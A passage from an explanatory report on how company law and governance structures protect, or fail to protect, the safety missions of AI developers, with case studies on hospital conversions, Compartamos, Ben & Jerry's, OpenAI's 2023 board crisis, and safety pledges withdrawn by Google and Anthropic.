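| UK company | Members' benefit, or another purpose in the articles | Shareholders | Any shareholder, with the court's permission | 75% of votes, unless entrenched | DeepMind, owned by Google |
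| UK community interest company | Community benefit | Members; the regulator can intervene | The regulator and members | Members, but they cannot remove the asset lock | No major developer |
| French *société à mission* | Company's interest, plus stated objectives | Shareholders, or as the articles provide | Prosecutor or any interested person, to remove the label | Usually two thirds of votes, or as the articles provide | No major developer |
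| German or Danish foundation-owned company | Foundation's purpose guides its votes | Foundation, if it has the votes | Mainly the public authority | Foundation's board, with official approval | Investors and a computing company |
| German GmgV (proposed) | Open, with profits locked in | Members, mostly one vote each | Not settled; cooperative federations would audit | Nobody, for the asset lock | None, not yet law |
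| Chinese private company | Company's interest, with regard to the public interest | Shareholders, sometimes including a state body | Shareholders | Two thirds of votes | ByteDance and Alibaba have state-held shares in subsidiaries |
| Delaware PBC | Balance of profit, affected people and public benefit | Shareholders, or as the charter provides | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock if listed | Board plus a majority of votes | Anthropic and OpenAI |

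### One decision in four cities

Suppose the board of a private company with no special mission lock withholds a finished model for six months because of its safety tests. The founders, who own 40% of the votes, agree with the board, but investors with the other 60% want to release the model now. The investors would probably lose a lawsuit in London, Paris, Beijing or Delaware, so they would do better to replace the directors.

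In London, a shareholder could ask the court for permission to bring a derivative claim, but *ClientEarth* suggests that the court would defer to a board that had honestly weighed the risks. The investors have less than the 75% of votes they would need to order the release. They can still demand a shareholders' meeting, which the directors must call within 21 days and hold within another 28. A simple majority could dismiss the board at that meeting, so the delay might last seven weeks instead of six months.

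If the managers of a French AI company delayed a release because of its social effects, any shareholder could sue them on the company's behalf without permission, but would have to prove mismanagement. The managers could answer that French law requires them to consider those effects. The investors' power to dismiss them would depend on the type of company. In a traditional public limited company, a majority of votes at a shareholders' meeting can remove directors at any time. In a simplified joint-stock company like Mistral, the articles might leave that power with the founders, in which case the delay would stand.

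In Beijing, a shareholder who wanted to sue the directors on behalf of a limited liability company would normally have to ask its supervisors to sue first, and would then have to show that the directors had broken the law or the company's articles. Investors with a tenth of the votes can call a shareholders' meeting, and a majority can normally replace the directors whom shareholders elect. A state-appointed director could vote against the delay but could not reverse it alone, unless the articles gave the state a veto. Officials who wanted the model could also pressure the company informally, and the board would have little hope of challenging that in court. Officials might equally welcome the delay, particularly if the tests had found political risks.

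In Delaware, the business judgment rule would probably defeat a lawsuit, but the investors could act faster than in London. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove directors by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it or the directors serve staggered terms. The investors might replace the board and have the model on sale within days.

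## Evidence on whether missions survive

Company law gives investors and boards many ways to abandon a mission, but it does not determine how often they do. AI developers are too few and too young to provide much evidence on this, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, small lenders, Danish industrial groups and an ice cream maker.

### Measuring mission drift

Mission drift is an organization's gradual movement away from its stated purpose. To measure it, a researcher picks an indicator of the purpose, records its level before the organization comes under pressure to drift, and compares later changes with those at similar organizations that did not face that pressure. For a hospital that exists to serve the poor, the indicator might be the share of patients on Medicaid. For an AI developer, it might be how long outside testers get with a model before its release.

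A worse score can reflect either drift or an honest revision. Suppose a developer promises eight weeks of testing and later cuts this to four. The cut is an honest revision if new automated tests find more dangers in four weeks than staff used to find in eight, but it is drift if the developer made it because a rival was about to release a model and now misses dangers it would have caught. Outsiders can't see the developer's motives, but they can check whether it published evidence for the change and whether the new promise is as demanding as the old one.

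Legal forms are hard to compare because companies choose their own. Founders who care a lot about a mission are more likely to set up a public benefit corporation, and they might have protected the mission just as well without one. Legal form also varies by industry. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) points out that nonprofits run most museums and universities but few industrial firms. Researchers therefore often study hospitals, where nonprofits and businesses do much the same work.

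### Hospitals that became businesses

Karen Joynt of the Harvard School of Public Health and her colleagues compared 237 American hospitals that had converted to for-profit ownership with 631 similar hospitals that had not, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at the comparison hospitals from the change at the converted ones. For example, the converted hospitals lost an average of 111 Medicare patients a year and the others lost 74:

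$$-111 - (-74) = -37$$

The 95% confidence interval ran from 224 fewer patients to 150 more, so the conversions may have had no effect on patient numbers. Profit margins rose 1.8 percentage points more at the converted hospitals. Death rates and quality of care did not differ measurably.

Healio (2014) reports that the proportion of patients on Medicaid fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to the comparison hospitals, with an interval from a 2-point fall to a 0.8-point rise. The change was not statistically significant, but the interval is consistent with a modest fall in the share of poorer patients. The researchers also found no sign that the extra money had improved care, although for-profit hospitals had often promised that it would.

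Older results are mixed. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that data from the 1990s, when hospitals faced less public reporting on quality, generally linked conversions to higher death rates. But the Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (2001) describes a study of 17 California conversions between 1980 and 1992 that found essentially no differences.

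The kind of owner may matter more than the tax status. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) found that complications such as falls and infections rose by about 25% at 51 hospitals after private equity firms bought them, relative to 259 other hospitals.

Conversion is therefore not reliably harmful, but this is only weak reassurance about AI. Medicare collects data on every hospital's patients and pays for their care on similar terms whoever owns the hospital, whereas no public body collects comparable data on the safety of AI models and no insurer pays developers to test them.

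### Lenders, foundations and benefit corporations

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, and many began as charities. Researchers often treat a rise in average loan size as a sign that a lender is drifting from its mission, because richer customers borrow more. Mersland and Strøm, in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), studied 379 lenders in 74 countries over eleven years and found no general increase in loan size, but lenders that became more profitable tended to make larger loans. Loan size is also an ambiguous indicator, because loans grow when poor customers prosper and borrow again.

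The best-known case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity, became a company in 2000 and listed its shares in 2007. Its existing owners sold 30% of the company for about $450 million, while its customers were paying close to 100% interest a year, including tax. The original charity and two development investors held about two thirds of the shares before the sale, so they could have insisted on lower rates. They argued that high profits would attract capital and let Compartamos reach many more people. OpenAI has made a similar argument about its need for capital.

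*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies. A commonly quoted figure from this research is that around 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with around 10% of other firms. Some of that gap probably reflects selection, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. A company can also survive without keeping to its mission.

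Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that the companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management. They thought distance made the foundation act more like an ordinary profit-seeking owner. This complicates the usual criticism that the OpenAI Foundation's board overlaps too much with the company's. Separate boards would reduce conflicts of interest, but a foundation that mostly sees financial reports might pay more attention to profit.

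Research on PBCs and certified B Corps has focused more on growth and reporting than on whether missions survive. Parker and colleagues (2019) studied 249 North American firms and found that B Corp certification slowed their growth in the short term. Haskell Murray (2015) checked whether benefit corporations had produced the annual reports that many states require, and found that fewer than a tenth had complied. Without those reports, a company could drift far from its mission before anyone had data showing the change.

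### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000, is the longest test of an independent board with contractual power over a company's mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats, chose their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of them requested it. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could veto uses of the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the money. Its chief counsel later said of the arrangement, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock" (quoted in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

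The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. By the board's account, it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, though it released disappointing results at about the same time. In June 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, the opposite of what the board wanted.

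The directors sued and reached a settlement that December. The settlement included $5 million for human rights groups and, after an amendment, $20 million for a Palestinian farming group. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever was blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying the trustees resisted basic oversight.

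Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the Ben & Jerry's board, disqualifying its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only two of the eight directors were left, both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

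On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of another. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s". He admitted this finding was in tension with the authority the contract gave the board. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

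Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed the directors improperly to weaken the mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments complied with the merger agreement. Mirza (2026) notes in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* that the new directors have worked on environmental justice, civil rights and free speech. The mission may therefore survive in some form, but the directors' willingness to oppose Magnum is untested.

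People who study the dispute disagree about who broke the arrangement. Fried and Reiter blame the independent directors, arguing that the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and that the board strayed from it. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.) The foundation's lawyers reply that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames the structure, which leaves a mission-driven subsidiary exposed to a parent company that nobody checks.

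Whoever was right about the boycott, the board could object but do little else. The staff answered to a chief executive Unilever had chosen, and Unilever could sell the rights the board was trying to withhold. The directors used the contract to obtain a settlement nominally worth $25 million, but when the payments stopped, they had no clear right to sue in the company's name.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

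OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled the whole business, which gave them far more power than the directors at Ben & Jerry's had. OpenAI had also warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

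Two days later the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to Fried and Reiter, a senior manager told the directors that they could not let the company die, and one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board’s mission". The board gave in overnight on November 21, and of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo stayed.

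The law firm that later reviewed the firing concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had legal control of the company, but they lost because its staff could move to Microsoft within days and get the computing power they needed there. The directors had also not prepared a public explanation, which might have kept the staff on their side.

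Fried and Reiter treat the two episodes as the same failure. In both, the directors chose their own successors, could override investors without answering to them, and had no financial reason to pursue the mission well. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors may do too much as well as too little, which is critics' usual worry. By doing too much, they may cause "double trouble", harming both investors and the mission. At OpenAI, for example, Altman stayed, while Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left to start competing companies.

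They doubt that the Hershey Trust or the Novo Nordisk Foundation shows that such conflicts can be managed, because both need their company's profits to carry out their purposes, whereas OpenAI's mission may require giving up profits. They add that the OpenAI Foundation's present directors may be deterred from halting a project because engineers could take it elsewhere.

The comparison is useful, but the OpenAI half is weaker. If the firing was about trust rather than safety, as the review found, it was not a failed attempt to make AI safer. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under a different chief executive. The cost to investors is also only part of the calculation. Guardians who wrongly cost investors $10 billion in each of nine disputes, but prevent $1 trillion of harm in the tenth, would still do far more good than damage. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is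 better off with OpenAI's guardians.

### Changed missions and withdrawn promises

OpenAI has reworded its mission several times. In 2015 it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A later version of the mission was to build artificial general intelligence "that is safe and benefits all of humanity". The current version, which doesn't mention safety, is to ensure that such intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that its words and approach had changed to serve the same goal.

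Removing the reference to safety attracted a lot of criticism but had little legal effect. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation had used nearly the present wording since 2020. Fried told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. Removing the line about financial return reflects a more important change, since by 2019 OpenAI needed to generate returns for investors.

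Google withdrew a more specific promise. After thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list of AI uses it had ruled out. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, defended the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The new principles commit the company to human oversight and respect for international law, but they permit some weapons that the old pledge excluded.

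Time reported in 2024 that when Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's leaders secured a promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. If that promise was binding, Hassabis was among the few people who might have enforced it, but he was now defending the change.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and instead promised regular public reports on its models' risks. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Fried and Reiter, reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

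This could be an honest revision, because a pause by one company may achieve little. But competition was predictable in 2023, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it would hold even when keeping it hurt the company. A report on a dangerous model protects less than a pause. Two months later Anthropic did restrict its Mythos Preview model at some sacrifice, so it had not given up caution altogether.

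On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The organizers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement had no legal force, and investors seem to have ignored it, since the shares were trading above their offer price at the end of the month.

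| Event | Legal constraint | Who could invoke it | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reinstates Altman, 2023 | The nonprofit directors' duty to its charitable purpose | Sitting directors and the attorneys general | Not publicly |
| OpenAI rewords its mission, 2015 to 2025 | Charity law, mainly for the certificate of incorporation | The attorneys general and perhaps donors | Not over the wording, though Musk and the attorneys general challenged the wider change |
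| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | None known | Possibly DeepMind's founders, under an unpublished agreement | No |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause, 2026 | The duty to balance; SB 53, which requires published reasons for changing a safety framework | Large shareholders for the duty; California's attorney general for SB 53; the trust could also replace directors | Not publicly |

Anthropic and Google were each able to withdraw a promise because it was a company policy. If Anthropic had put its pause commitment in its charter, it would have needed a shareholder vote to drop the commitment. California's SB 53 makes such changes more visible, but a company can comply by explaining why it made them.

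### Money, votes and an enforcer

The Danish foundations combine several protections that are usually separate. They hold enough votes to choose the company's board and enough shares to fund themselves from the dividends, and a public authority can remove the foundations' directors. A hostile investor cannot buy them out or cut off their funding. Ben & Jerry's directors had seats and vetoes, but their pay and their foundation's income came from the company they were supposed to restrain.

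A charitable owner needs plenty of money that doesn't depend on the company's commercial success. Compartamos's charitable owner had plenty of votes, but it also made a fortune from the company's high interest rates. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is nearly all OpenAI stock, so a long delay to a model could reduce what the foundation has to spend. Gradually selling some shares to hire its own safety researchers would strengthen its position, because their jobs would not depend on the share price.

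An outside enforcer also needs its own resources. The clearest reversal in the AI cases came in May 2025, when OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with two attorneys general, who had their own staff and did not have to prove standing. Ben & Jerry's directors spent years in litigation before a judge ruled that they could not bring most of their claims.
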